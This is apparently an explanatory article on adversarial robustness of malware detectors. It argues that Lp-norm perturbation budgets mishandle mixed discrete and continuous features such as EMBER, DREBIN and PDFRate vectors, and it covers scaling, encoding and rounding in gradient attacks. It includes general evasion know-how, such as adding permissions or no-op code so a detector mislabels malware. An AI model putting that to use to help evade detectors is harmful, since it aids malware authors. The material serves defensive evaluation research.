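# Why Lp-norm threat models fit poorly to malware features that mix discrete and continuous values

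## Malware feature vectors and what an Lp budget assumes

A malware detector is a trained model that labels a file or app malicious or benign. A static detector does this without running the file. A feature extractor measures the file and writes the measurements into a fixed-length list of numbers called the feature vector, which is the model's only input. Malware authors have a reason to keep altering a file until the model labels it benign. Adversarial robustness researchers study how much alteration a model can withstand, and they usually cap the alteration with an Lp norm, one of a family of formulas for the length of a vector.

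The Lp budget comes from image classification, where the vector is a grid of pixel values. Malware vectors mix yes/no indicators with categories, counts, sizes and ratios. Whether one number can measure a change to all of these at once depends on what the entries are, and three widely studied feature sets show how much these entries vary.

### Three feature sets

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is a public benchmark for Windows program files, known as portable executables or PE files. It includes features from 1.1 million files and the code that computes them. The paper's example file takes up 33,334 bytes on disk and 45,056 in memory. It imports 41 functions from system libraries, has no digital signature, and contains a code section named .text that is 3,584 bytes long, with an entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look) of 6.37.

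Some of these values go into the vector as they are, and others need conversion. The extractor counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs and divides by the total, so the byte histogram holds shares that sum to one. A second histogram pairs byte values with the entropy of the 2,048-byte window around them. Imported functions have no fixed list of names, so EMBER uses the hashing trick, in which a hash function assigns each library-and-function name to one of 1,024 bins. Different names can land in the same bin. The hash also gives each name a plus or minus sign, so a bin's value can be negative. Section data are hashed similarly, but the extractor adds the section's size in bytes to the bin chosen by its name.

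The first version of the vector had 2,351 entries, and a group of features describing the file's data directories later brought the total to 2,381. Hashed imports take up 1,280 of these entries. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (Connors and Sarkar, 2022) tabulates the range of each group. No byte-histogram entry exceeds 1, while values in the group that includes file size reach about 8.6 billion.

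Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, rebuilt the benchmark with 3.2 million files in six formats, among them Android apps and PDFs. Their version 3 vector has 2,568 entries. The additions include:

- every field of the old DOS header;
- hashed records from the Rich header, which describes how the file was compiled and linked;
- facts about the signing certificate, such as whether the signer issued it to themselves;
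- 88 entries for errors and warnings that come up when software parses the file;
- ratios such as a section's size on disk to its size in memory.

For files that are not Windows programs, only the first 696 entries carry information, and the rest are always zero. Joyce and colleagues also assembled a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still used the older EMBER for experiments.

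DREBIN, for Android, is much more uniform. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, extracted eight sets of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs, such as permissions. The other four come from the disassembled code and include suspicious system calls and network addresses. Every string in the dataset gets its own entry, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if not. That makes roughly 545,000 entries, nearly all zero for any one app. The detector is a linear model that adds up one learned weight per string present. Later detectors often keep only about 10,000 strings, but Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found that 0/1 encoding over a fixed vocabulary still predominated in this line of work.

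PDFRate has the most mixed features of the three. The full system uses 202 features, of which only 135 are publicly documented. *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) lists those 135, most of which come from simple pattern searches over the raw document, such as the number of font objects, the number of lower-case letters in the title, the creation time in seconds, and the ratio of pages to file size. Smutz and Stavrou handled binary, discrete and continuous values largely alike. This was harmless because their classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it doesn't matter that one threshold is in bytes and the next in seconds. The mix of types and units becomes a problem when someone needs to compute a distance between two of these vectors.

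| Kind of feature | EMBER | DREBIN | PDFRate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | File has a signature | App requests permission to send SMS | The document's two ID values differ |
| Category | Target machine type | None | PDF version |
| Count | Imported functions | None | Font objects |
| Size or time | File size in bytes | None | Creation time in seconds |
| Ratio or other continuous value | Share of each byte value; section entropy | None | Pages relative to file size |

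EMBER's hashed bins fit none of these rows well. An import bin is a signed count of names that may be unrelated, and a section-size bin holds a byte count whose position in the vector depends on the section's name.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write $x$ for the original vector, $x'$ for the altered one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the change. The four usual measures are:

- L0, the number of entries that changed: $\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}$
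- L1, the sum of absolute changes: $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$
- L2, ordinary Euclidean length: $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$
- L-infinity, the largest single change: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$

(Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling $\delta$ does not double it, but the name has stuck.)

Four entries from Anderson and Roth's example file record whether the file has a signature and how many imported functions, symbols, and strings that look like web addresses it has. Their values are $(0, 41, 0, 0)$. If an altered vector is $(1, 39, 0, 2)$, then $\delta = (1, -2, 0, 2)$, and the change has size 3 in L0, 5 in L1, 3 in L2 and 2 in L-infinity.

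For pure 0/1 vectors, the L0, L1 and L2 distances depend only on how many indicators change. Flipping $k$ of them gives $k$ in both L0 and L1 and $\sqrt{k}$ in L2. The L-infinity distance is 1 whether one permission changes or a thousand do, so it is close to useless as a limit on changes to DREBIN vectors. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accordingly suggest that work on binary features may want to look at L0 more closely than L-infinity.

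### The standard attacker problem

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. In malware detection the goal runs in one direction: the attacker wants malicious files labelled benign and has little use for the reverse. For knowledge, the usual advice is to assume the attacker has full details of the model. The norm fills in the remaining part, capability. Given a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, a true label $y$ and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the model gets the label more wrong, the attacker solves

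$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. One measure of robustness is the worst-case loss within this budget, averaged over many samples. Another measure, which uses no budget, is the average size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to tackle the first problem. As Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects $\delta$ back into the allowed region if it exceeds the budget. For L2, projection shrinks $\delta$ until its length is $\epsilon$. PGD needs a usable gradient, which a neural network provides but a decision tree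 does not, so PGD results on EMBER features usually concern neural networks rather than the boosted trees that Anderson and Roth released as a baseline.

Adversarial training puts the same attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

At each step the attack alters some training samples, and the model then learns to classify the altered versions correctly. For malware, Erdemir and colleagues perturbed only malicious samples, as is common in the field. The budget now affects the detector as well as the test, because the model learns to resist whatever perturbations the norm ball contains, realistic or not.

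### Feature space and problem space

Everything above describes changes to vectors, but real attackers work with files. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize this distinction in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of actual objects, here programs or documents, and the feature space $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of numeric vectors. A feature mapping $\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}$ maps each file $z$ to its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ such that the detector labels $x + \delta$ benign. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for an edit that turns $z$ into a working file $z'$ such that the detector labels $\varphi(z')$ benign. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks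 Using Conserved Features*, call an attack realizable when it changes the file itself and preserves the file's malicious function.

Getting from a vector back to a file is the hard part. This is easy for images because the altered pixel values, apart from some rounding, are the altered image. For Windows files, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* that an exact or even approximate inverse of the mapping from files to feature vectors is almost impossible to find. One reason is that a feature such as the byte histogram records how often each byte occurs but not the order, so an enormous number of different files share the same histogram, and almost none of them would run. Other vectors match no file at all. Even if someone finds a working file whose vector lies near $x + \delta$, the detector may still flag it, because the decision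 boundary can pass between the two vectors.

A successful feature-space attack on a malware detector is weak evidence that anyone can evade the detector in practice. Herzog and colleagues treat such an attack as a theoretical upper bound on what an adversary can do.

### Why the norm works for images

In image classification the norm does three jobs at once, and it is easy to miss that they are separate.

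An $L_p$ budget stands in for similarity. If no pixel in a picture of a cat changes by more than a small $\epsilon$, a person still sees the same cat, so the correct label has not changed and any change in the model's answer is a mistake. Carlini and colleagues identify the underlying assumption that small changes under the chosen measure do not alter the true class.

An Lp budget also represents the attacker's capability. Image researchers commonly assume that the attacker sets pixel values directly. Because those pixels are the model's input, a limit on $\delta$ is a limit on the attacker's actions.

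An Lp budget is also mathematically convenient. PGD can project onto a norm ball with little computation, and two groups that use the same $p$ and $\epsilon$ can compare results. Carlini and colleagues call Lp threat models highly limited even for images, but they value the models' precision and argue that a defense that fails an Lp test will almost certainly do poorly under more realistic threat models.

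Only the mathematical job carries over to malware intact. PGD runs on EMBER vectors without errors, which is part of the difficulty, because nothing in the output shows that the other two jobs aren't being done.

### What the budget takes for granted

The earlier change $\delta = (1, -2, 0, 2)$ adds one signature, removes two imported functions, and adds two web addresses. Giving that change a single size involves four assumptions.

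One assumption of an Lp budget is that the entries have comparable units. Under L1, gaining a signature counts as half as large a change as gaining two web addresses, and nothing about Windows programs justifies that ratio. The problem is worse across the whole vector, where an L-infinity budget in raw units that lets file size grow by one kilobyte also lets every byte share take any value between 0 and 1.

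The norm is also symmetric. If $\delta$ is within budget, so is $-\delta$, so removing two functions uses as much of the budget as adding two. This is fine for a pixel, which an attacker can brighten or darken equally easily. In a program, an attacker can usually add content that the program never uses, but removing content risks taking out something the malware needs. For example, an app that sends premium text messages has to request the permission to do so. Pierazzi and colleagues write software limits as separate lower and upper bounds on each entry, $\delta_{lb} \le \delta \le \delta_{ub}$, so a feature that an attacker can only add has a lower bound of zero.

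An Lp budget also assumes that, apart from sharing the budget, features are independent, so an attack may change any of them without changing the rest. In a real file, removing two imported functions lowers the import count and changes the hashed bins for those functions. Byte shares must sum to one. PDFRate's features include a creation time, a modification time and the difference between them, so any two determine the third. Tong and colleagues give the example of a vector in which a PDF has gained an object and become smaller, with no other edit. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for entries that change as a by-product of an edit aimed at something else.

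The remaining assumption is that every point near a real input is itself a real input, or close enough. This works for images, because rounding the values of a slightly altered picture gives another picture. But a file cannot have 0.4 of a signature or import 40.3 functions, though both values lie well inside an L2 ball of radius 1 around the example file. The EMBER2024 layout gives an even clearer example, since no PDF could produce a nonzero value, however small, beyond the 696th entry of its vector.

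Even with all four problems fixed, so that the budget had sensible units, one-sided limits, linked entries and only valid vectors, it would still measure the wrong thing. An image attack has to stay small because a large change might alter what the image shows. A file is malware because of what it does when it runs, so the attacker's real constraint, as Carlini and colleagues point out, is to preserve that behaviour, which does not always require a small change. Tong and colleagues note that a large change to the features can preserve the behaviour and a small one can break it. An attacker can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, which moves the vector a long way but leaves the payload alone, while deleting one JavaScript tag from a PDF barely moves the vector and may disable the attack.

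The same thing happens with the EMBER example file. Windows ignores section names when it runs a program, so renaming .text does not change how the program runs. But the name determines which bin holds the section's 3,584 bytes. Unless the old and new names share a bin, the rename moves 3,584 from one entry to another, an L1 change of 7,168 in raw units from the size bins alone. Deleting two imported functions that the payload calls changes the import count by two and the hashed function bins by about two more. An L1 budget of 100 therefore forbids the harmless rename but allows the deletion that breaks the program.

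## Setting one budget for features in different units

In raw units, a change of 100 bytes uses as much of an L1 budget as a change of 100 imported functions. Neural networks train badly when one input runs into the billions and another never exceeds 1, so researchers usually rescale the features first and attack the rescaled values. Because $\epsilon$ then limits the change in rescaled units, the choice of scaler determines how many functions the attacker may add and whether the attacker may flip an indicator at all.

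### From raw units to scaled units

The common scalers subtract one constant from each feature and divide by another:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}.$$

In min-max scaling, $m_i$ is the smallest value in the training files and $s_i$ is the distance from the smallest to the largest, so every training value lands between 0 and 1. In standardisation, $m_i$ is the mean and $s_i$ is the standard deviation. If an attack changes the raw value by $\delta_i$, the constant $m_i$ cancels and the scaled value changes by $\delta_i / s_i$. The budget is then

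$$\left\| \left( \frac{\delta_1}{s_1}, \frac{\delta_2}{s_2}, \dots, \frac{\delta_n}{s_n} \right) \right\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

So an ordinary Lp budget on scaled inputs is already a weighted budget in raw units. Researchers can choose the weights themselves, based on feature statistics or how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. Otherwise, the scaler determines the weights.

Suppose the number of imported functions in a training set ranges from 0 to 10,000, with a standard deviation of 200. One indicator is present in half the files, and another in 1%. An indicator present in a share $p$ of files has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for the common indicator and 0.0995 for the rare one. The table gives the size of three changes under each scaling, then what an L2 budget of 3 permits if the attack stays within the observed range.

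| | Raw | Min-max | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 200 imports | 200 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Flip the 50% indicator | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flip the 1% indicator | 1 | 1 | 10.05 |
| Most imports the attack can add | 3 | 10,000 | 600 |
| Can it flip the 1% indicator? | Yes | Yes | No |

In raw units, flipping the rare indicator is as large a change as adding one import. It is equivalent to adding 10,000 imports under min-max scaling and about 2,010 under standardisation. With standardised inputs and $\epsilon = 3$, the attacker can add up to 600 imports, or flip the common indicator and add up to 447, but cannot flip the rare one. Changing the scaler therefore changes the threat model, even if $\epsilon$ stays at 3.

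L-infinity has the same problem. Under min-max scaling, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker add 1,000 imports, because that is a tenth of the range, but it permits no flips, because each flip changes a feature by 1. L-infinity also applies the budget to each feature separately, so the attacker can move every other count by a tenth of its range at the same time.

Standardising features is reasonable because it gives them all the same spread. Erdemir and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance assumes this, and also assumes that features are uncorrelated, which standardising doesn't fix. One unit then means one standard deviation for every feature. But how much a feature varies among files doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to change. After standardisation, adding a string that 1% of apps contain counts as a change about five times larger than adding one that half of them contain,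 though both may take the same edit.

How far flipping a rare feature moves an app also depends on the share of malware in the dataset. Take a permission that 2% of malicious apps request and no benign app does. If half the dataset is malware, 1% of apps have the permission and flipping it moves an app by about 10. If only a tenth is malware, the prevalence drops to 0.2% and the same flip moves an app by about 22, although the permission and the attacker have not changed.

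### Flipping indicators under each norm

On raw or min-max scaled inputs, flipping a binary indicator changes it by 1, so an L-infinity budget below 1 permits no flips and a budget of 1 or more permits all of them at once. At $\epsilon = 0.9$, PGD can still move an indicator from 0 to 0.9, and whether that becomes a flip depends on how the researchers round it.

For indicator features, an L1 budget is the maximum number of flips, and under L2 the maximum is the square of the budget. Raising an L2 budget fivefold, from 5 to 25, therefore raises the maximum 25-fold, from 25 flips to 625.

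Of the four measures, only L0 is unaffected by rescaling, because a nonzero change stays nonzero after division by $s_i$. But L0 ignores magnitude, so flipping one permission and raising a size entry by a million bytes both count as 1. A change that counts as 1 is also not necessarily minor. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". They count this as an L0 change of 1, though it may rightly reverse the lender's decision.

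Standardisation makes indicators still less uniform. It divides each indicator by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is never more than 0.5. Every flip therefore changes the standardised value by at least 2, and an L2 or L-infinity budget below 2 rules out all flips. At an L-infinity budget of 3, the attacker can simultaneously flip every indicator whose prevalence lies between 12.7% and 87.3%, but no others. This would be a strange rule for DREBIN, where most strings are rare. Adding a string that appears in one app in 10,000 changes its indicator by 100 standardised units.

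### Swapping categories

A category has no inherent numeric value, so the encoding assigns one. Windows program files store the target machine type as a code, which is 332 for 32-bit Intel processors, 448 for an older ARM type and 34,404 for 64-bit Intel and AMD. If a model takes the code as a number, moving from 32-bit Intel to ARM is a change of 116, and moving to 64-bit Intel is a change of 34,072. The codes are only labels, so these distances don't measure how different the machine types are.

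One-hot encoding avoids the false ordering. Each possible value gets its own column, and a file has a 1 in exactly one of them. Swapping one category for another turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two discrete vectors differ, is 2. The swap also costs 2 in L0 and L1, $\sqrt{2}$ in L2, and 1 in L-infinity. Every swap is now the same size, which is an improvement, but some oddities remain:

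- An L2 budget of 1 is enough to erase the category, leaving a column group with no 1 in it, and too small to replace it with another. The attack can reach the meaningless vector but not the meaningful one.
- A yes/no fact costs 1 to change if it has a single column. If someone encodes it as a two-value category with two columns, it costs $\sqrt{2}$ in L2 and 2 in L1.
- Standardising the columns brings prevalence back in. Swapping between two categories that each cover half the files costs 2.83 in L2, while swapping from a category with half the files to one with 1% costs 10.25.

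*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared the encodings in six earlier papers on attacks against tabular data, which has columns of mixed types. One paper dropped the categorical features, one used integer labels, two used one-hot columns, and two cut the continuous features into discrete bins. A budget such as $\epsilon = 0.5$ would permit different changes under each approach.

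He and colleagues used min-max scaling and one-hot columns in their own experiments. On a census dataset with 105 columns, 99 of them one-hot, four of the five attacks on neural networks changed most of the numerical columns but at most about 1% of the one-hot columns. The fifth, PGD, changed about half of the one-hot columns, but that figure counts any nonzero change, so it includes columns that moved by a fraction and never switched a category. They suggest that researchers look at distances built for mixed data, such as Gower's distance, which compares each feature according to its type.

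Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that better encoding solves the problem. Their example is a fraud detector that uses a payment's amount and the device that sent it. They argue that the L2 and L-infinity norms give no way to judge whether changing "Android phone" to "iPhone" is a small change, and that it is unclear whether the size of the change matters, since the fraudster is limited by the expense of making it. Malware detection seems to have a similar problem. One-hot encoding makes all machine types equally far apart, but an attacker who wants to switch a program from one type to another needs a program that runs on the new type.

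### Long tails and logarithms

File sizes and counts have many small values and a few enormous ones, and these extremes can determine the scale for the whole feature. Suppose a size entry in EMBER runs from 0 to the maximum of about 8.6 billion that Connors and Sarkar reported. Under min-max scaling, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets the entry grow by up to about 860 million bytes. Doubling the size of Anderson and Roth's 33,334-byte example file changes the scaled value by about 0.000004.

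A single outlier can change how many extra imports a budget allows. If a new training set includes one file with 100,000 imports, the same budget of 0.1 allows 10,000 extra imports instead of the 1,000 in the earlier example.

Standard deviations are only slightly less fragile. In a set of 999 one-megabyte files and one 1,000-megabyte file, the standard deviation is about 32 megabytes, so one standardised unit is about 32 times the size of all but the largest file.

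The usual remedy is a logarithm, for example $u = \log(1+x)$, which turns equal ratios into equal distances. This compresses extreme values, but the budget in raw units now depends on the file's starting value. With natural logarithms and an L-infinity budget of 0.5, a file that imports 41 functions can add 27 more, while a file that imports 4,100 can add 2,660. A logarithm may well suit the detector, because the difference between 10 and 20 imports is probably more informative than the difference between 4,010 and 4,020. It is harder to justify as a description of the attacker, because adding 27 unused functions takes about the same effort in either file.

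### Hashed bins

The size of an edit to EMBER's hashed import features also depends on which bins and signs the hash function assigns to the names. Adding two imported functions that land in different bins changes the raw bin values by $\sqrt{2}$ in L2. The change is 2 if they share a bin and a sign, and 0 if they share a bin but have opposite signs, because they cancel.

For large edits this mostly averages out. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected squared L2 length from adding $k$ functions is exactly $k$, the same as for $k$ separate indicators. The L1 length doesn't average out this way, because cancellations and overlaps can only make it smaller.

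Standardising the bins does more damage, because the unit then depends on the bin rather than the function. A rarely used function may share a bin with one that many programs import. If that bin's standard deviation is 0.5, adding the rare function changes the bin's standardised value by 2. If the hash had put the function in a bin with a standard deviation of 0.1, the change would have been 10.

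### Adding and removing still cost the same

The norm's symmetry is still a problem after dividing by $s_i$, since $|\delta_i|/s_i$ is the same for $\delta_i$ and $-\delta_i$. Adding or removing the rare indicator counts as a change of 10.05 either way. Kireev and colleagues give this symmetry as one of their reasons for replacing distances with costs, which can differ for an increase and a decrease.

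A logarithm introduces some asymmetry. Under the budget of 0.5, the file with 41 imports can gain 27 but lose only 16. This matches an attacker who finds adding easier, but the asymmetry comes from the curve of the logarithm and would be the same for a feature that is easier to reduce. Indicators get no asymmetry, since they change by $\log 2$ in either direction.

The symmetry matters more for some file formats and attacks than for others. Most attacks that edit real malware only add content. Erdemir and colleagues also tested PDF detectors against EvadeML, for which a symmetric budget is less wrong because the attack can add, remove and swap a document's objects.

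### Why published budgets cannot be ranked

Lp budgets are common in work on tabular data. Of the 53 attack papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 used an Lp norm in the attack's objective. Twelve reported the norms of their perturbations without discussing what the norms meant for the plausibility of the altered data. A larger budget does not necessarily mean a harder test.

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sets a default L2 budget of 0.5 for five datasets, one of them a collection of Windows programs. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) keeps 0.5 for attacks on three of those datasets and uses 0.3 during adversarial training. Erdemir and colleagues used L2 distances of up to 25 on EMBER. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) also caps the L2 distance in its attack on a detector of traffic from botnets, which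 are networks of hijacked computers. Its best-known figure, 12, is the number of network connections the attacker has to add, not a distance.

| Study | Data | Features | Reported budget or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues | Credit, botnet, phishing, medical and malware data | 28 to 24,222 | L2 of 0.5 by default; also 0.25, 1 and 5 |
| Djilani and colleagues | Credit, phishing and medical data | 28 to 186 | 0.5 for attacks, 0.3 for training |
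| He and colleagues | Eleven general datasets | 5 to 105 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Erdemir and colleagues | EMBER | 2,381 | L2 up to 25 |
| Chernikova and Oprea | Botnet traffic | 756 | 12 added connections |

An L2 budget of 25 permits very different attacks on EMBER depending on how the features are scaled. With min-max scaling, an attack could move all 2,381 entries by half their range at once, which is close to no limit at all. With standardised inputs, it could flip at most six indicators of 1% prevalence, which is fairly strict.

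Even with identical scaling, the same L2 budget is a different test for datasets with different numbers of features. If an attack spreads a budget of $\epsilon$ evenly over $n$ features, each can move by $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, that is 0.094 for 28 features and 0.0032 for 24,222. The dataset with more features is not necessarily safer, because an attacker can concentrate the change on a few features instead.

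In the benchmark's malware results, all five models that Simonetto and colleagues tested kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under attack, with ordinary training and no defence. They call these models completely robust, and say the dataset is hard to attack because it has so many features and each constraint involves most of them. The budget may also be part of the reason. If the features for imported libraries and functions are yes/no entries, an L2 budget of 0.5 is too small to flip even one of them under raw, min-max or standardised scaling. The attack could then change only the continuous entries, and a real attacker who adds one import would be outside the threat model.

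Comparisons within one dataset and one preprocessing pipeline are much more reliable. On the credit data, Djilani and colleagues found that two general-purpose tabular models kept 8.5% and 10.2% accuracy under attack, against 52.6% for the most robust specialised model at the same budget. Measured robustness still depends on the budget. On the phishing data, Simonetto and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network called TabNet had 91.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and 0% at a budget of 5.

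Matching budgets within a study also takes care. Erdemir et al. compared several ways of distributing the perturbation and chose $\epsilon$ for each so that the average L2 size was about equal. This is fairer than giving every method the same $\epsilon$, but the sizes are equal only in the units the scaler produced. He et al. called it methodologically unsound to compare models and datasets at each one's best budget. They instead used the most common best value for each attack, which was 0.3 for PGD. This makes the settings uniform, but 0.3 of one feature's range need not be comparable to 0.3 of another's.

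### What a paper must report

Kireev and colleagues note that an acceptable perturbation size has to come from domain knowledge. A reader can check that judgement only if the paper gives enough information to turn $\epsilon$ back into changes to a file:

- The norm, and the stage at which the attack applies it. Raw values, scaled values and one-hot columns give different budgets.
- The scale $s_i$ for each feature, or the scaling rule and the training files behind it, along with any logarithm or cap on extreme values.
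- The number of input columns after encoding. Simonetto and colleagues list 28 features for their credit data in one place and describe 47 inputs after one-hot encoding in another.
- The budget in raw units for a few features that a malware analyst would recognise, such as bytes, imports, and flips of a common and a rare indicator.
- Which features the attack may change, in which directions, and how it handles fractional values.
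- The size of the changes the attack actually made, separately for indicators, categories and continuous features.
- Results at several budgets, including one large enough for the model to fail.

Reporting the actual sizes of the changes also helps readers catch mistakes that the stated budget alone would not reveal. For one network on the 105-column census data, He and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 4.42 between the original inputs and those altered by PGD. Under the standard budget, which lets each column move by at most 0.3, the distance cannot exceed $0.3\sqrt{105}$, or about 3.07. Their appendix lists a budget of 1 for that network, which would allow a distance of 4.42, so the run probably used 1 instead of 0.3.

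A usable statement of the budget for the example at the start of this section would be short: "We limit the L2 norm to 3 after standardising each feature on the training set. An attacker can either add up to 600 imports or flip two indicators that are each present in half the files, but cannot flip any indicator present in fewer than 12.7% or more than 87.3% of files."

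## Treating indicators and counts as continuous numbers

PGD moves in small steps, but an indicator has no valid values between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore relax the features during the attack, letting an indicator take any value from 0 to 1 and a count be fractional. The attack follows the gradient through these intermediate vectors. At the end, the researchers convert the result back to valid values, and this conversion can determine whether a detector looks robust.

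Relaxation is popular because direct search takes a lot of computation. A vector of 10,000 indicators has 10,000 possible single flips and about 50 million possible pairs, so trying every combination soon becomes infeasible as the number of flips grows. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that discrete features also make the search non-differentiable and non-convex. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck, and there is no slope to follow unless relaxation supplies one. The approach is still in use. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026), for example, builds altered malware vectors from repeated signed-gradient steps inside a box that limits each feature separately.

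### Rounding back to zero and one

Take a detector that adds up weights and labels a file malicious if the total is 0 or more. One malicious file scores 1.2. It lacks ten indicators, each of which would lower the score by 0.3:

$$s(x) = 1.2 - 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i.$$

Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 1.2, and adding any of ten permissions the file lacks lowers the score by 0.3. A relaxed attack treats the ten permission indicators as continuous and raises each from 0 to 0.45. The score falls to $1.2 - 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.45 = -0.15$, which is benign, but a file can't have a fraction of a permission. Deterministic rounding at a threshold of 0.5 returns every indicator to 0 and the score to 1.2, so the detector looks robust. Yet an attacker can evade it by adding any five of the ten permissions, which lowers the score to −0.3.

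The budget determines which result is misleading. The relaxed change has an L2 size of 1.42, while five flips have a size of 2.24. Under an L2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can make only two flips, which leaves the score at 0.6. The detector is robust to that attacker, so the relaxed attack's success was a false alarm. If the threat model allows five flips, the detector is vulnerable, as the relaxed attack indicated, and the failure after rounding is misleading.

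Randomized rounding treats each fractional value as a probability, so an indicator at 0.45 has a 45% chance of becoming 1. In the example, this flips 4.5 indicators on average, and about half of all draws succeed by flipping five or more. Ten independent draws include at least one success 99.9% of the time, so a paper that uses randomized rounding should report how many draws it made per file.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, propose a third method, prioritized rounding. It starts from the original vector and ranks the features by how far the relaxed attack moved them. It then flips them in that order, running the detector after each flip, and stops as soon as the label is benign. In the example, the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the method stops at five flips. It uses the relaxed solution only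 to rank features, so it doesn't matter that every value was below 0.5. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi say the ranking also uses a feature's importance to the model, but their pseudocode sorts only by the size of the movement.

Rounding causes two smaller problems. First, it can push an attack over its budget. Changing five indicators from 0 to 0.9 gives an L1 distance of 4.5, but rounding turns this into five flips and a distance of 5, so the budget should be checked after rounding. Second, it can leave a file with no category when a one-hot feature has values such as 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, which all round to 0. Picking the largest value instead ensures that the file has exactly one category. None of these methods restores relations between features, such as an import count that has to match the imports.

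### When the gradient points away from a useful flip

Rounding can only work with what the relaxed attack found. Suppose a single indicator determines the score as follows:

$$s(x) = 2 + 4x - 6x^2.$$

At $x = 0$ the slope is 4, so a small increase in $x$ makes the file look more malicious, and a gradient attack that minimizes the score keeps the indicator at 0. But flipping it to 1 gives $2 + 4 - 6 = 0$, a reduction of 2 points, which is more than six of the flips in the first example would achieve. Small steps from 0 don't reach this lower score because the score first rises to 2.67 at $x = 1/3$ and doesn't drop below its starting value until $x$ passes $2/3$. No rounding method helps, because $x$ never leaves 0.

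The hump doesn't affect the score of any real file. The function $2 - 2x$ gives the same scores at 0 and 1, and its slope leads PGD from 0 toward 1. Two detectors can therefore give the same score to every file that could exist, and PGD can still produce different results on them, because it depends on how they behave at values no file has. Starting PGD from a random point above $1/3$ would find the flip from 0 to 1, and so would testing the flip directly.

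Attacks that flip whole indicators predate most of this literature. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked networks trained on DREBIN. At each step, they computed the gradient of the network's benign output and added the absent feature with the largest gradient. They allowed at most 20 additions, all in the manifest. Between 35% and 84% of previously detected malware evaded detection, depending on the network. Every intermediate vector was valid, so the attack needed no rounding. But it still used the gradient to choose flips, and it fails if no absent feature has a positive gradient, as would happen at the first step of the one-indicator example.

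Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, compared four attacks on Windows files represented by 22,761 indicators for system functions. All four could only add features. Two took signed-gradient steps through fractional values and then rounded, one deterministically and the other at random. At each step, Bit Gradient Ascent turned on every feature whose gradient was large relative to the rest. Bit Coordinate Ascent flipped only the top-ranked feature at each step and kept the best vector it had visited. It would solve the one-indicator example because it flips that feature even when the gradient predicts a worse score.

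They also trained a network against each attack, and the results are a good warning about testing a defence only against the attack that shaped it:

- The network trained with deterministic rounding let through 6.4% of malware under its own attack and 99.2% under the method of Grosse and colleagues.
- The network trained on Bit Coordinate Ascent let through 7.9% under its own attack and 99.5% under deterministic rounding.
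- The network trained with randomized rounding did best. It let through at most 7.0% under the four attacks and 35.0% under the method of Grosse and colleagues.

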